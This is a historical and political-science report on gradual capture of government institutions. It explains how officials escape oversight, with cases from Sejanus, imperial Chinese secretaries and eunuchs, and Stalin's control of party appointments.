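# Gradual concentration of power inside governments, and how officials escape oversight

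## What gradual capture is and how officials are watched

Gradual capture occurs when someone inside the government gains control of an institution step by step while its formal rules and oversight stay in place. The official usually keeps his original title but becomes able to decide more matters that others have the legal right to decide. The courts, committees, inspectors or superiors responsible for watching him fail to notice or fail to respond. Historians have described this pattern in royal households, and political scientists have described it in modern democracies.

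An early example is Lucius Aelius Sejanus, who became prefect of the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, in AD 14. The post's legal powers were moderate and changed little while he held it. But early in the AD 20s he moved the Guard's cohorts from barracks all over Rome into one camp, where they could receive orders at the same time and see how many they were. After the emperor, Tiberius, withdrew to the island of Capri, soldiers under Sejanus's command carried much of his mail. According to one ancient account, Tiberius learned what Sejanus was planning only when Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, warned him privately. In October of AD 31 Tiberius denounced Sejanus in a letter to the Senate, and Sejanus died the same day.

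Sejanus had gained *effective power*, the practical ability to determine the outcome, even though Tiberius had kept all the *formal authority*, the legal right to decide. The ease of Sejanus's fall shows that Tiberius could have dismissed him at almost any time, but for some years Tiberius had no good way of learning that he should.

### A test for capture

We can sort most cases by asking whether the people entitled to stop or replace the official can still find out what he does and act on what they find.

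Both halves appear in research on democratic backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions by people in government. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) divides accountability into answerability (the duty of officials to publicise and justify their actions) and punishment (the capacity of citizens or other agencies to impose consequences). *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines backsliding as the removal of constraints on elected leaders. These constraints include the rules on who can compel the executive to provide information and who can block it from acting alone.

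A coup also fails the test, but everyone can see it. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo describes a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright and takes power all at once. Both kinds happen on a specific date, and opponents know then what they are opposing. Executive coups have also become rarer. Bermeo counts five in democracies during the 1990s and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013.

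Ordinary delegation is hard to tell apart from capture, because it also leaves an official deciding things that the law assigns to somebody else. The standard terms for the two parties are the *principal*, who delegates a task, and the *agent*, who carries it out and usually knows more about it. According to the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation*, delegation goes wrong for the principal when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without getting consent in advance, the two want different things, and the principal has no effective check on what the agent has done. Almost every senior official acts without asking first, and many disagree with their superiors, but neither fact is alarming while the check still works.

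It can be hard to tell from outside whether oversight works. Officials who know that a legislature could cut their budget or end their careers may adjust their behavior in advance, so a committee that never intervenes might be in full control or might have given up. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a field divided on this point. Some scholars assume that expert bureaucrats systematically mislead legislators, while others point to how much oversight goes on. Oversight therefore has to be judged by what the monitor could do, and sometimes nobody finds that out until a monitor tries.

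Petty corruption differs from capture in what it targets. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1998) distinguished corruption, in which an official obtains illegal advantages for himself or his associates, from encroachment, in which one state agency trespasses on the lawful authority of another. He suspected that encroachment is the greater long-run danger to democracies because it can end them, while corruption weakens them. A customs officer who takes a bribe to wave a crate through does not affect the auditors who check his work. If he pays the auditors too, he has begun to capture the people who oversee him. An official doesn't have to be a crook to take part in capture. The officials O'Donnell had talked with over the years mostly believed they were serving some common good, and saw formal rules as obstacles to get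 around while avoiding damaging consequences.

The most contested boundary is between gradual capture and lawful reform by an elected government. Voters elect governments to make changes, which can include changes to courts, agencies and election rules. Bermeo notes that established democracies routinely alter their laws on elections, communications and associations, and that some of the institutions under attack have shielded corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners. To avoid false alarms, Waldner and Lust count a case as backsliding only if it degrades at least two of electoral competition, participation and accountability. Their rule excludes ordinary disputes over district boundaries or executive privilege, but it could also miss a government that disabled its auditors and touched nothing else, which is a serious omission for someone defending a check. Judged by the question above,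 a reform that moves power to a minister is unobjectionable if parliament, courts and voters can see how the minister uses that power and can take it back.

Most officials answer to several people at once, so an official may escape oversight by some of them but not others. An aide who hides an operation from the legislature with the president's blessing, for example, has escaped the legislature's oversight but not the president's. A superior may also know everything and choose to do nothing. This is consent if he is content with what he sees, but if he fears the official or is indebted to him, his power to act is only formal.

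### What a monitor needs

A *monitor* is a person or body, such as a court, inspector general, committee or auditor, charged with watching an official and reporting or stopping abuse. O'Donnell wrote that accountability between state agencies depends on bodies that have the legal power to act against other officials, are willing and able to use it, and have enough autonomy from those they oversee. For the cases that follow, this report divides a monitor's needs into four: information, independence, the power to act, and a reason to act.

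Information comes first because the rest is useless without it. A monitor does not need to match the official's expertise. McCubbins points out that legislators can draw on staff, interest groups and private citizens, and need only enough information to infer whether an agency is serving their interests. Their difficulty is judging whether what they hear is accurate. An official therefore gains more from controlling what reaches the monitor than from hiding any one fact, since whoever selects the papers also shapes the monitor's sense of what is missing. An official can also keep information from a monitor by working through a *proxy*, a person, company or foreign state that acts for the official outside the channels that monitors watch. The official's files are then complete and honest, but they do not cover the operation because it takes place elsewhere.

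The classic text on independence is still James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), written to defend the proposed American constitution. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. Without independence in pay, he thought, independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal." He made an exception for judges, whom other branches could appoint, because permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. A weaker form of such tenure is now called *removal protection*, a rule that an officeholder may be dismissed only for stated causes or by a stated procedure. It guards against threats but does less against *patronage*, the use of appointments and favours to create officials who depend on the person who grants them, because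 a patron can appoint friends as monitors and the rule will then protect them. Independent officials can also become unaccountable. O'Donnell's example was Brazil, where the judiciary had won great autonomy and very high salaries with no visible improvement in its work.

A monitor that is well informed and free of improper influence still needs the power to act. Steps well short of dismissal appear to matter. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, the legal scholar Brian Feinstein found that congressional oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how US agencies behave, which he thinks scholars have too often overlooked. But Congress's most severe sanctions usually require legislation, which needs both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. McCubbins concludes that an agency can survive by pleasing any one actor able to block the bill. Officials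 at such an agency can then ignore most of their overseers.

When drafting a statute, it is easiest to overlook overseers' need for a reason to act. Madison proposed tying the interest of the officeholder to the rights of the office, so that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He called this combination of constitutional means and personal motives the great security against "a gradual concentration" of powers in one department. The arrangement depends on legislators defending the legislature, which those who care more about their party may not do. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* (2023) argues that partisanship in the US Congress has eroded members' interest in investigating wrongdoing on their own side. Even without parties, each member has grounds for leaving oversight to a colleague, because it benefits everyone but burdens the person who does it.

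Losing any one of the four can disable a monitor, though few governments rely on a monitor that has all of them. A newspaper may have information and a strong motive but no power to punish, while a court has power and tenure but must wait for someone to bring it a case. O'Donnell concluded that oversight agencies rarely succeed in isolation and that effective accountability comes from networks of them, running up to the high courts. A network can survive the weakness of one body, but it also gives an ambitious official more places to attack. O'Donnell named Alberto Fujimori of Peru, Boris Yeltsin of Russia and Carlos Menem of Argentina as presidents skilled at breaking up such networks with divide-and-conquer tactics.

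### Police patrols and fire alarms

Monitors get their information in two main ways, whose usual names come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In *police-patrol oversight*, the monitor looks for trouble through routine inspections such as audits, site visits and standing hearings. In *fire-alarm oversight*, the monitor waits for outsiders or insiders to complain, and then responds.

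Patrols take up the time of legislators and staff, turn up much that doesn't interest voters, and can cover only a sample of what an agency does. Alarms shift the work of searching onto the people who are hurt. They also let politicians take credit for fixing a problem that a constituent has already said is important. McCubbins argues that alarms probably secure better compliance too, because the sanctions that follow are targeted. Legislators can build alarms into procedure. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce that they are considering a new policy, take comments, explain their decisions by the evidence and leave a public record, so that an interested party has time to call a member of Congress before the decision is final.

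The argument is persuasive for regulators whose decisions affect organised industries with lawyers, but it applies poorly to capture. An alarm needs somebody who notices the harm, understands who caused it, has somewhere to report it and is not too frightened to do so. The early steps of capture, such as moving a filing system or an appointments desk, often harm nobody in particular, so nobody complains. In a security service, the people affected may never learn that a file on them exists, and the insiders who do know are usually the official's subordinates, whose careers he controls. Alarms can also be false, since interest groups have motives to accuse an honest agency.

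Patrols do reach secret and slow-moving matters, at least in principle, but they miss anything an official keeps out of the records or has time to tidy up before the visit.

McCubbins reported that alarms were the most common form of congressional oversight. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used new data and found that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. This is evidence against the idea that nobody is watching. It doesn't settle whether oversight works, because Selin treats oversight partly as symbol and signal, and a legislature can hold many hearings without learning what an official has carefully hidden. A later section discusses game-theoretic models of when a monitor will look and when it will act.

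### When the official is the elected leader

Bermeo calls it *executive aggrandizement* when elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, usually by legal means. Each change goes to some kind of vote or is decreed by a freely elected official, so the executives can present it as the will of the people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) uses the same term for the many cases in the past twenty years in which elected leaders have gradually dismantled democracy.

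Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan is one of Bermeo's main examples. His party won the 2002 election decisively and raised its share of the vote in 2007 and again in 2011. A 2010 referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president appoint fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. In 2014 parliament gave the justice minister power to appoint members of the council that governs judges and to control the board that disciplines them. Within six months, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law let the national intelligence agency collect data from any entity in the country without judicial permission or review. Voters or their representatives had approved all of these changes, and some of them reduced the power of military and civilian elites who had poor democratic records of their own. Even critics conceded that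 the programme had "a democratizing edge." But together, the changes left the courts much less able to find out what the executive was doing or to stop it.

Opponents of such a programme have trouble choosing when to fight. Rules on judicial councils and electoral districts are too technical to draw mass protests, and the judges and journalists who do object look like interest groups defending their privileges. Bermeo thought the slow pace also had an advantage, because as long as some institutions survive, they can correct the others and voters can take power back. One of her examples was the Venezuelan opposition's victory in the legislative election of December 2015. But within two years the president's allies had used the courts and a new constituent assembly to strip that legislature of its powers.

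Executive aggrandizement is one form of gradual capture. Unlike the people behind other forms, such as a police chief or a palace secretary, the elected leader can defend his actions by pointing to an election. He also has means that they lack, above all the ability to rewrite the rules under which his monitors work.

### Seven routes

The seven cases below differ in the main route by which power shifted. They cannot show how common capture is, which the later comparison takes up. All seven also came to light eventually, and an official who escaped his monitors completely may have left historians no evidence.

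In imperial China, secretaries and eunuchs gained power by handling the documents through which the emperor ruled. Joseph Stalin used an administrative post in the Soviet Communist Party to build a patronage network through appointments. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the American FBI and its predecessor from 1924 to 1972, relied on the files he kept. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, White House staff used private and foreign proxies to carry on operations that Congress had restricted. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence adviser to President Fujimori of Peru, bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television stations. Viktor Orbán's governments in Hungary used law, including a new constitution, and their record raises the problem of *entrenchment*, arrangements that keep a group's people or rules in place after it loses office. The most recent case is the United States since 2025,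 where the president has removed monitors, and lawyers still disagree about how much of this was lawful.

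## Imperial China, where secretaries and eunuchs controlled the emperor's documents

For most of the two thousand years after 221 BC, a Chinese emperor made the final decision on every appointment, sentence and tax. He governed mainly by reading memorials, the documents that officials across the empire sent him, and his written replies had the force of law. According to the ancient histories, the First Emperor of Qin set himself a daily weight of bamboo documents to read and did not rest until he had finished. Few of his successors could have kept that up. In eight days of 1384, by a Ming dynasty count, the Hongwu Emperor received 1,660 memorials raising 3,391 separate matters. At five minutes per memorial, reading them would have taken about seventeen hours a day, not counting the time needed to write replies.

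So other people sorted the memorials, summarised them and drafted the answers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) treats their power as a failure of verification. An intermediary who controlled how the emperor checked what he was told did not need to seize the throne. Niu writes mainly about AI in government and uses the dynasties as illustrations, so the history needs checking against historians' work. Much of it holds up, but in two of the three episodes below the emperor lacked something other than information.

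### The Qin: a deer before the court

Zhao Gao managed the First Emperor's carriages and taught law to Huhai, one of the emperor's younger sons. In 210 BC the emperor fell ill on a tour of the provinces and wrote to his eldest son, Fusu, calling him to the capital for the emperor's funeral. He sealed the letter and gave it to Zhao Gao to send, but died before it went out. Only Huhai, Zhao Gao, the chancellor Li Si and five or six eunuchs knew of the death. According to the *Shiji*, the history that Sima Qian completed about a century later, Zhao Gao persuaded Huhai and Li Si to replace the letter with an order for Fusu to kill himself. A forged edict then made Huhai the Second Emperor.

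The historian Hsing I-tien (邢義田, 2025), in *趙高與秦朝的終結* ("Zhao Gao and the end of the Qin"), describes how Zhao Gao, as head of palace security, then persuaded the young emperor to stop holding court and stay in the inner palace, so that all business passed through Zhao Gao. He arranged for Li Si to request audiences just when the emperor was enjoying himself. Li Si got a written warning to the emperor, but the emperor told Zhao Gao about it and put him in charge of investigating Li Si, who was executed in 208 BC.

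A year later Zhao Gao, by now chancellor, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the people around him which it was. Some said nothing, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later found legal pretexts to destroy those who had said "deer", and from then on the whole court feared him.

Because the chancellor asked the officials what the animal was in front of the court, everyone heard the answers and saw everyone else hearing them. This created what game theorists call common knowledge: each person knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Niu argues that the danger of telling the truth became common knowledge in this way. Questioning the officials one at a time would also have shown the chancellor who was willing to contradict him, but they would have learned nothing about one another. A man who said "horse"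 in private could still suppose that most of his colleagues had said "deer" and would back him if he moved against the chancellor.

Common knowledge matters here because officials can safely oppose a powerful minister only if others join them. Suppose that each of twenty officials would speak against Zhao Gao if he expected ten others to do the same. Even if all twenty detest him, none will expect ten allies after watching fifteen of the group call a deer a horse, so none will speak.

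The claim also had to be absurd. If Zhao Gao had misstated the size of a rebel army, an official who agreed with him might have been honestly misinformed, but nobody mistakes a deer for a horse. Testing the officials in public was risky, because if the whole court had said "deer", everyone would have learned at once that they could defy the chancellor. Zhao Gao was probably fairly sure of the result, since, as Hsing notes, he had placed most of the officials himself. In a version by Lu Jia, who wrote closer to the events, the court split evenly, which would have been a much worse result for him.

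The officials who said "horse" were too frightened to contradict Zhao Gao, but they were not necessarily his supporters, and Niu reads too much into their answers when he says they showed absolute compliance. Soon afterwards Zhao Gao forced the emperor to kill himself and hung the imperial seal on his own belt, but no official would follow him. He had to give the seal to Ziying, a member of the imperial family, who had a eunuch stab him. Ziying surrendered to a rebel army within about three months of taking the throne.

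The Second Emperor could see that the animal was a deer, but he could not find out what his officials thought by asking them within Zhao Gao's hearing. RTHK's *指鹿為馬*, a Hong Kong radio lecture on the episode, attributes the emperor's death partly to his complete isolation from his ministers. He could have questioned them separately, gone back to holding court, or given the case against Li Si to a different investigator. In 209 BC this would have meant giving up some leisure and quarrelling with Zhao Gao, his old tutor. By 207 BC Zhao Gao's relatives commanded the palace guards, and asking might have got the emperor killed.

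It is uncertain how much of this happened. In *Framing the Qin collapse*, Tong (2021) compares the *Shiji* with a bamboo manuscript on the same events and argues that Sima Qian and his father reworked their sources to support a lesson, that Qin fell partly because its rulers would not take advice and its ministers failed to give it. The story of a court too scared to call a deer a deer fits that lesson suspiciously well. In the manuscript, the First Emperor himself chooses Huhai as his successor, without any forgery. Hsing thinks Sima Qian knew this version and rejected it, and he trusts the *Shiji* over a text composed to persuade. Scholars also disagree about whether Zhao Gao was a eunuch.

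### The late Tang: which reports arrived first

The An Lushan rebellion of 755–763 nearly destroyed the Tang dynasty. Its emperors' own generals had turned on them, and they wanted people they trusted to carry orders quickly. In 765 Emperor Daizong assigned eunuchs to handle his paperwork, and the holders of this post became the commissioners for privy affairs. The historian Michael Hoeckelmann notes that Tang commissionerships had started as temporary posts, which the court dissolved once a task was done. After the rebellion, commissioners took over more and more of the government's work.

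The commissioners began as messengers but came to decide which memorials the emperor saw first and which waited, a change Niu calls "routing capture". They could sometimes influence his decisions without forging or destroying anything. For example, if a report of famine arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign, it cannot affect that decision. This example is hypothetical, and Niu gives no documented case of a delayed report, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven.

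To detect missing documents, an emperor would have needed someone other than the commissioners to keep a list of everything sent to him, which he could compare with what arrived. A few clerks could have kept this list. But any extra step would have slowed a channel meant to be fast, and the emperor would then have had to act on what he found.

That last part became close to impossible, because eunuchs also commanded the Shence Army, the main force at the capital. People called its two commanders and the two privy commissioners the "four nobles", and the commissioners could influence the choice of chancellors and even of emperors. Emperor Wenzong was well informed about all this. According to a later chronicle, he complained that his own household slaves controlled him. In 835 he and a few ministers plotted to kill the leading eunuchs, but troops under eunuch command killed the ministers instead.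 Niu leaves out the army, which explains why an emperor who knew what was going on could do so little about it. The warlord Zhu Wen finally ended the eunuchs' power by massacring them in 903, and four years later he took the throne.

Scholar-officials wrote nearly all of the standard histories, and they competed with eunuchs for influence over the emperor. Ouyang Xiu, whose *New Tang History* is Niu's source on the commissioners, was a scholar-official who wrote about a century and a half after the dynasty fell. Hoeckelmann also draws on excavated tomb epitaphs, and finds that officeholding clans sent biological or adopted sons into the palace as eunuchs, so some families belonged to both camps. He argues that these eunuchs and their many commissionerships helped to keep the late Tang stable. Epitaphs flatter the dead, but they also show eunuchs adopting sons and passing influence down for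 generations. This undercut one of the main reasons emperors trusted eunuchs, which Hsing explains was that they were unlikely to take the throne.

### The Ming: who held the red brush

In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the chancellorship to keep all executive power for himself. Somebody still had to read the memorials sent to the throne, and his successors came to rely on grand secretaries. A grand secretary read each memorial and attached a slip with a suggested reply, which the emperor could approve in red ink or replace with his own. Niu explains that the draft usually became the decision because rejecting it required the emperor to work through the case himself and write another answer, while approving it took only a stroke of the brush.

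Niu's account covers only the secretaries, but eunuchs handled the same papers after them. Emperors wrote only a few replies a day in their own hand. Eunuchs in a palace office called the Directorate of Ceremonial copied out the rest in red, so the final version could differ from the slip. *The Eunuchs in the Ming Dynasty*, a general study, also covers their work in espionage, tax collection, imperial monopolies and the review of court cases. This range of work gave whoever led them something close to a government of his own.

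In the early 1620s, the eunuch Wei Zhongxian controlled the Tianqi Emperor's documents. The emperor had come to the throne at fourteen, and Wei was close to the emperor's former wet nurse. According to the official Ming history, Wei could not read, and other eunuchs read for him. He would bring up state business while the emperor was absorbed in carpentry, and the emperor would tell him to deal with it. By 1624 Wei also ran the Eastern Depot, the palace's secret police.

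That year Yang Lian, a senior official of the Censorate, which was responsible for accusing officials of misconduct, wrote a memorial listing twenty-four crimes by Wei. According to the official history, Yang meant to present it in person at the dawn audience, but the emperor cancelled the audience. Afraid that word would leak, Yang handed the memorial in at a palace gate, which put it in the hands of the people it accused. The emperor had one of Wei's allies read it aloud, and the man skipped the most damaging passages. Yang received a reprimand. When he planned to try again in person, Wei kept the emperor away from court for three days. Then several hundred eunuchs, with armour under their robes, lined the steps of the audience hall. Yang died in prison the next year.

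Scholars who sympathized with Yang compiled this history under the following dynasty, so the carpentry may be a caricature. The account of how the memorial went astray is easier to believe, because this required only the ordinary handling of documents.

The emperor could have read the memorial himself or let Yang speak, which would have taken perhaps an hour. He could also have checked for quieter tampering without redoing all the work, by comparing five randomly chosen red copies a day with the secretary's slips. If the eunuchs had altered one reply in twenty, he would have had about a 23 percent chance of finding an alteration on the first day and a 92 percent chance within ten days. He would have needed a separate register to detect memorials removed from the pile. No method would have worked if the emperor did not want to check.

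No institution ever removed Wei. The Tianqi Emperor died in 1627, at twenty-one, and his half-brother succeeded him. Within three months the new emperor ordered Wei out of the capital, and Wei hanged himself on the road.

### Countermeasures, and what became of them

When one set of officials grew too strong, emperors often built another from their personal staff. *前漢後期における中朝と尚書*, a Japanese study of the Han dynasty's inner court and imperial secretaries, describes how both gained importance from the first century BC. By the Tang, these offices had grown into the Three Departments, the central organ of government, and were part of the slow outer bureaucracy that emperors used eunuchs to bypass. After the eunuchs fell, ordinary officials took over their post of privy commissioner, which became one of the highest in the state.

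Censors could accuse almost anyone, but their accusations usually passed through the same people who handled every other memorial. Warnings occasionally reached the emperor another way. In the fifteenth century, a palace actor called Achou played a drunk before the Chenghua Emperor. The drunk kept shouting when he heard that the emperor was coming, but went quiet at the name of the eunuch Wang Zhi.

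The most thorough remedy was the Qing dynasty's secret palace memorial, which developed gradually under the Kangxi Emperor (1661–1722) and was greatly extended by his son, the Yongzheng Emperor. Selected officials wrote directly to the emperor and sent their memorials in locked boxes. He answered in red in his own hand and returned the paper to its author. Several officials in one province could write without knowing what the others had reported, so he could compare their accounts. The system required much work from the emperor, and Yongzheng often read and annotated into the night. In *晚明清初文書行政內廷路線考述*, a study of how documents moved through the inner court, Ma Zimu (馬子木) credits the system with changing the distribution of power as well as the flow of information, with effects that lasted into the late Qing.

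Even Yongzheng relied on an informal group of trusted men in the inner court, and Ma recounts how they became a permanent body, the Grand Council, early in the next reign. In the Qianlong Emperor's old age, a grand councillor named Heshen dominated the government, and officials who wrote to the emperor got used to sending the council a copy. When Qianlong died in 1799, his son arrested Heshen within days and banned the copies. A Han emperor had given much the same order more than 1,800 years earlier. Everyone who wrote to the throne then had to supply a duplicate, which the head of the secretariat opened first, and he held back anything he disliked.

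## Stalin and control of party appointments, 1922–1929

China's secretaries and eunuchs gained power by controlling what the emperor read. In the Russian Communist Party, which ruled alone after the civil war of 1918–1921, the rules gave final authority to a Congress of several hundred elected delegates. Joseph Stalin became the party's general secretary in April 1922. The Central Committee could have removed him from the post at any full meeting, but by the end of 1929 he had driven all his main rivals out of the leadership. The usual explanation is that he appointed the officials who picked the Congress delegates.

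Many early accounts came from people Stalin had defeated, and historians long accepted them in outline. Since the party archives opened in the early 1990s, some historians have argued that the appointments mattered less than historians had thought, or worked differently.

### Who could remove whom

On paper, authority ran upwards from the members, who elected local committees and, through provincial conferences, the delegates to the Congress.

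| Body | What it did | Who elected it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Had final authority over policy and party rules; met about once a year | Provincial party conferences |
| Central Committee | Led the party between Congresses | Congress |
| Politburo | Decided policy from week to week | Central Committee |
| Orgburo | Managed the party's organisation and senior postings | Central Committee |
| Secretariat | Ran the party's offices, under the general secretary from 1922 | Central Committee |
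| Central Control Commission | Policed the conduct of members, including the leaders | Congress |

The historian E. A. Rees notes in *Leaders and Their Institutions* that even the Politburo was formally answerable to the Central Committee and the Congress. The committee was small enough to act. It had 27 members and met every two months, according to *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*, Stalin's report to the 1923 Congress. It also had a working procedure for dismissals. Archontology, a reference site on officeholders, lists four secretaries whom the committee relieved of their duties between August 1924 and April 1927, but the committee never dismissed Stalin, the general secretary.

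### Why the post looked administrative

In 1922, Lev Kamenev, a Politburo member, proposed Stalin for the post of General Secretary. The Central Committee approved him unanimously, with Vladimir Lenin, the party's leader, taking part. The notice in the party newspaper Pravda, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), mostly lists his office hours, which were noon to three on Tuesdays, Fridays and Saturdays. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Lenin's Succession*, describes the Secretariat of the time as "not a particularly exalted institution," and earlier secretaries had handled correspondence, files and circulars without becoming powerful.

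A few people had already complained that Stalin held too many jobs. Days before the appointment, the economist Yevgeny Preobrazhensky asked the Congress how one man could run two government ministries while sitting on the Politburo, the Orgburo and a string of committees. One of the ministries, the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, was supposed to check on the rest of the state. Souvarine (1978) recounts in *Stalin* that Lenin defended the arrangement by pointing to a shortage of capable people. Boris Souvarine, a French communist who had broken with Moscow in the 1920s, hated Stalin, but this exchange is on the public record.

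The general public barely knew Stalin's name. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after him, told a party congress in 1956 that 99 percent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924. *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, a volume of historical essays, describes him as having accumulated great power before he became famous. The men at the top knew him much better, and they can't have thought he was harmless, even if they thought his job was dull. Rees concludes from the archives that insiders already regarded him as the favourite to succeed Lenin, because of his skill in political fights and his capacity for office work.

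### From the personnel file to the Congress

The Secretariat's influence over the party Congress began with its records and assignment department, often called by its Russian abbreviation, Uchraspred. The department, which had existed since 1920, kept a register of "responsible workers", meaning officials with some authority, and moved them between posts. Stalin told the 1923 Congress that a correct policy was only half the matter, because the party also had to fill posts with people "able to accept these directives as their own." Until then the department had dealt only with party committees in the provinces and districts. He wanted it to cover every branch of the administration, and it had already registered about 1,300 factory managers. A year later, in *Thirteenth Congress of the R.C.P.(B.)*, Stalin (1924) reported that the register had grown from about 5,000 officials to about 15,000.

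By Stalin's figures, the department posted 10,000 party workers in the year before the 1923 Congress, more than 4,000 of them to responsible jobs, and 6,000 the following year, 4,000 of them to responsible jobs. He warned the delegates that the figures might not be completely accurate, but the fall in the total fits his stated aim of replacing mass mobilisations with individual selection. In 1924 the department merged with another to form Orgraspred. Souvarine, drawing on the political scientist Merle Fainsod, gives 8,761 placements between the Congresses of December 1925 and December 1927, and about 11,000 in the two years before the Congress of 1930. The system of posts that party bodies filled or approved in this way became known as the *nomenklatura*.

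Most of these postings did not affect who led the party, but those of the provincial committee secretaries did. These secretaries ran the party in their provinces and, through it, the local government. In August 1922 a party conference approved a rule requiring the next higher body to confirm provincial and district secretaries. The historian Alexander Reznik reports that Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest colleague in the Secretariat, defended that year's rule changes by saying they only matched existing practice. *Communist Party Building*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, explains that in many places the committee still voted, but on a candidate whom a superior had "recommended".

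The best figures on how many provincial party secretaries were elected come from *The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy* (1991) by Alexander Podsheldolkin, a Soviet historian who had access to secret party statistics. He counted 191 people who served as provincial secretaries between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923. Only 97 had been elected, and the other 94 had been recommended or appointed. Preobrazhensky, a critic without access to the files, underestimated the practice when he told the 1923 Congress that about 30 percent of secretaries were "recommended".

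The Secretariat also monitored the provinces. Instructors from Moscow inspected more than two thirds of the regional organisations during 1922. They had no formal power to give orders, but Podsheldolkin found hardly any cases in which a committee rejected their main proposals. Provincial committees sent the Secretariat regular reports, one of them secret. The Secretariat sent them circular letters that opened with the words "The Central Committee decided", though the secretaries usually drafted these without consulting Central Committee members.

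The evidence is weakest for the next step, in which secretaries influenced the choice of delegates. The *Declaration of the Forty-Six* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), which forty-six prominent communists sent to the Politburo in October 1923, protested that "the secretarial hierarchy" increasingly selected the members of conferences and Congresses, and that free discussion in the party had disappeared. The signatories knew the party well, but they were losing an argument inside it and gave no figures. A secretary did have means of influence, since he ran the office that prepared the provincial conference and could see who spoke against him there.

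The delegates elected the Central Committee, which confirmed the general secretary, who could then keep appointing party secretaries. Each step followed the rules or a recent amendment to them.

Officials also had personal reasons not to make trouble. In the summer of 1922, Central Committee members and regional secretaries earned 43 roubles a month, when the average wage was just under 7. Senior officials at the centre also received 12 kilos of meat a month, while many people in the country were going hungry. The Secretariat decided case by case who could rest at a sanatorium abroad at the party's expense.

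The party leadership could also punish dissent by sending people to distant posts. Souvarine illustrates this with an invented middling official, Ivanov, who has a wife, children and a room he waited years to get. When the party proposes to send him to Arctic Siberia, he accepts the official line. The practice was older than Stalin's appointment as General Secretary. At the 1920 Party Congress, a delegate complained that the leadership had sent one critic to Norway, another to the Urals and a third to Siberia. In 1921, under Lenin, it sent the trade union leader Mikhail Tomsky to Turkestan after his union congress passed an unwelcome motion.

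### Lenin's testament

Lenin was best placed to stop this, but he had a stroke in May 1922, seven weeks after Stalin's appointment, and took hardly any part in politics until October. After further illness in December, he began to dictate notes for the next Congress. One of them, dated 24 December, warned that Stalin "has concentrated immense power in his hands" and might not always use it carefully. An addition of 4 January 1923 called Stalin too rude for the post and asked the comrades to find a way to remove him. These notes became known as Lenin's testament. Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin has questioned whether Lenin dictated them, but the party leaders of the time, including Stalin, treated them as genuine.

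Lenin had also proposed, at the top of his list of remedies, enlarging the Central Committee to "a few dozen or even a hundred" members. He made this proposal in *Letter to the Congress*, the first of the notes. He wanted workers to fill the new seats and steady a body that personal quarrels might split. Stalin took up the idea and asked the 1923 Congress for at least forty members. He argued that the committee needed people in touch with local work, and remarked that people from the districts often decided its disputes when they intervened. The larger committee had room for more provincial officials just as the Secretariat was extending its control over provincial postings. The reform was meant to restrain the leaders, but it probably helped Stalin because he dealt most with the provinces.

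Lenin died in January 1924. His widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, gave his notes about his colleagues to the Central Committee shortly before the Congress that May, and Kamenev read them to a closed meeting of the committee and senior delegates. According to Boris Bazhanov, an aide of Stalin's who later fled abroad, Grigory Zinoviev told the meeting that Lenin's fears about the general secretary had proved groundless, while Leon Trotsky kept silent. The leaders arranged for each delegation to hear the notes separately, with no debate in open session and no publication. Delegates did not learn how other delegations had reacted, so those who agreed with Lenin could not tell how many others did. Stalin offered his resignation to the new Central Committee, which refused it and re-elected him on 2 June.

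The party later denied that the testament existed and called it a forgery when it appeared abroad. Soviet readers could not see the full text until 1956.

Zinoviev and Kamenev could probably have removed Stalin in 1924 if they had joined Trotsky. But the man they feared was Trotsky, who led the army, was the most famous communist after Lenin, and had attacked the whole leadership in October 1923. The introduction to *Trotsky's October 23, 1923 letter to the Central Committee* (2023) lists the Politburo members and candidates who signed a joint reply to that attack: Zinoviev, Kamenev, Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov, Tomsky, Mikhail Kalinin, Molotov and Stalin. By the end of 1930, Stalin had driven five of the other seven out of the leadership.

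His colleagues also had more ordinary reasons to keep him. The testament criticised every leader it named, so none of them gained by publishing it. Someone had to do the Secretariat's work, and Stalin did it well. Keeping him posed a future risk to all of them, while Trotsky posed an immediate one. In 1924 they knew well what Stalin was doing and had full power to stop him, but they had no pressing reason to. When they later had a reason, they no longer had the votes to do it. This sequence closely resembles the political scientist Milan Svolik's model of how a leader becomes too powerful for his colleagues to restrain.

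### Three defeats

At the 1923 Congress Stalin accused a critic, Nikolai Osinsky, of trying to break up the leading group step by step. He said Osinsky was praising two of the leaders and attacking Zinoviev so as to "get rid of one for the time being" and deal with the others later. Over the rest of the decade, the leading group was broken up in much the same way.

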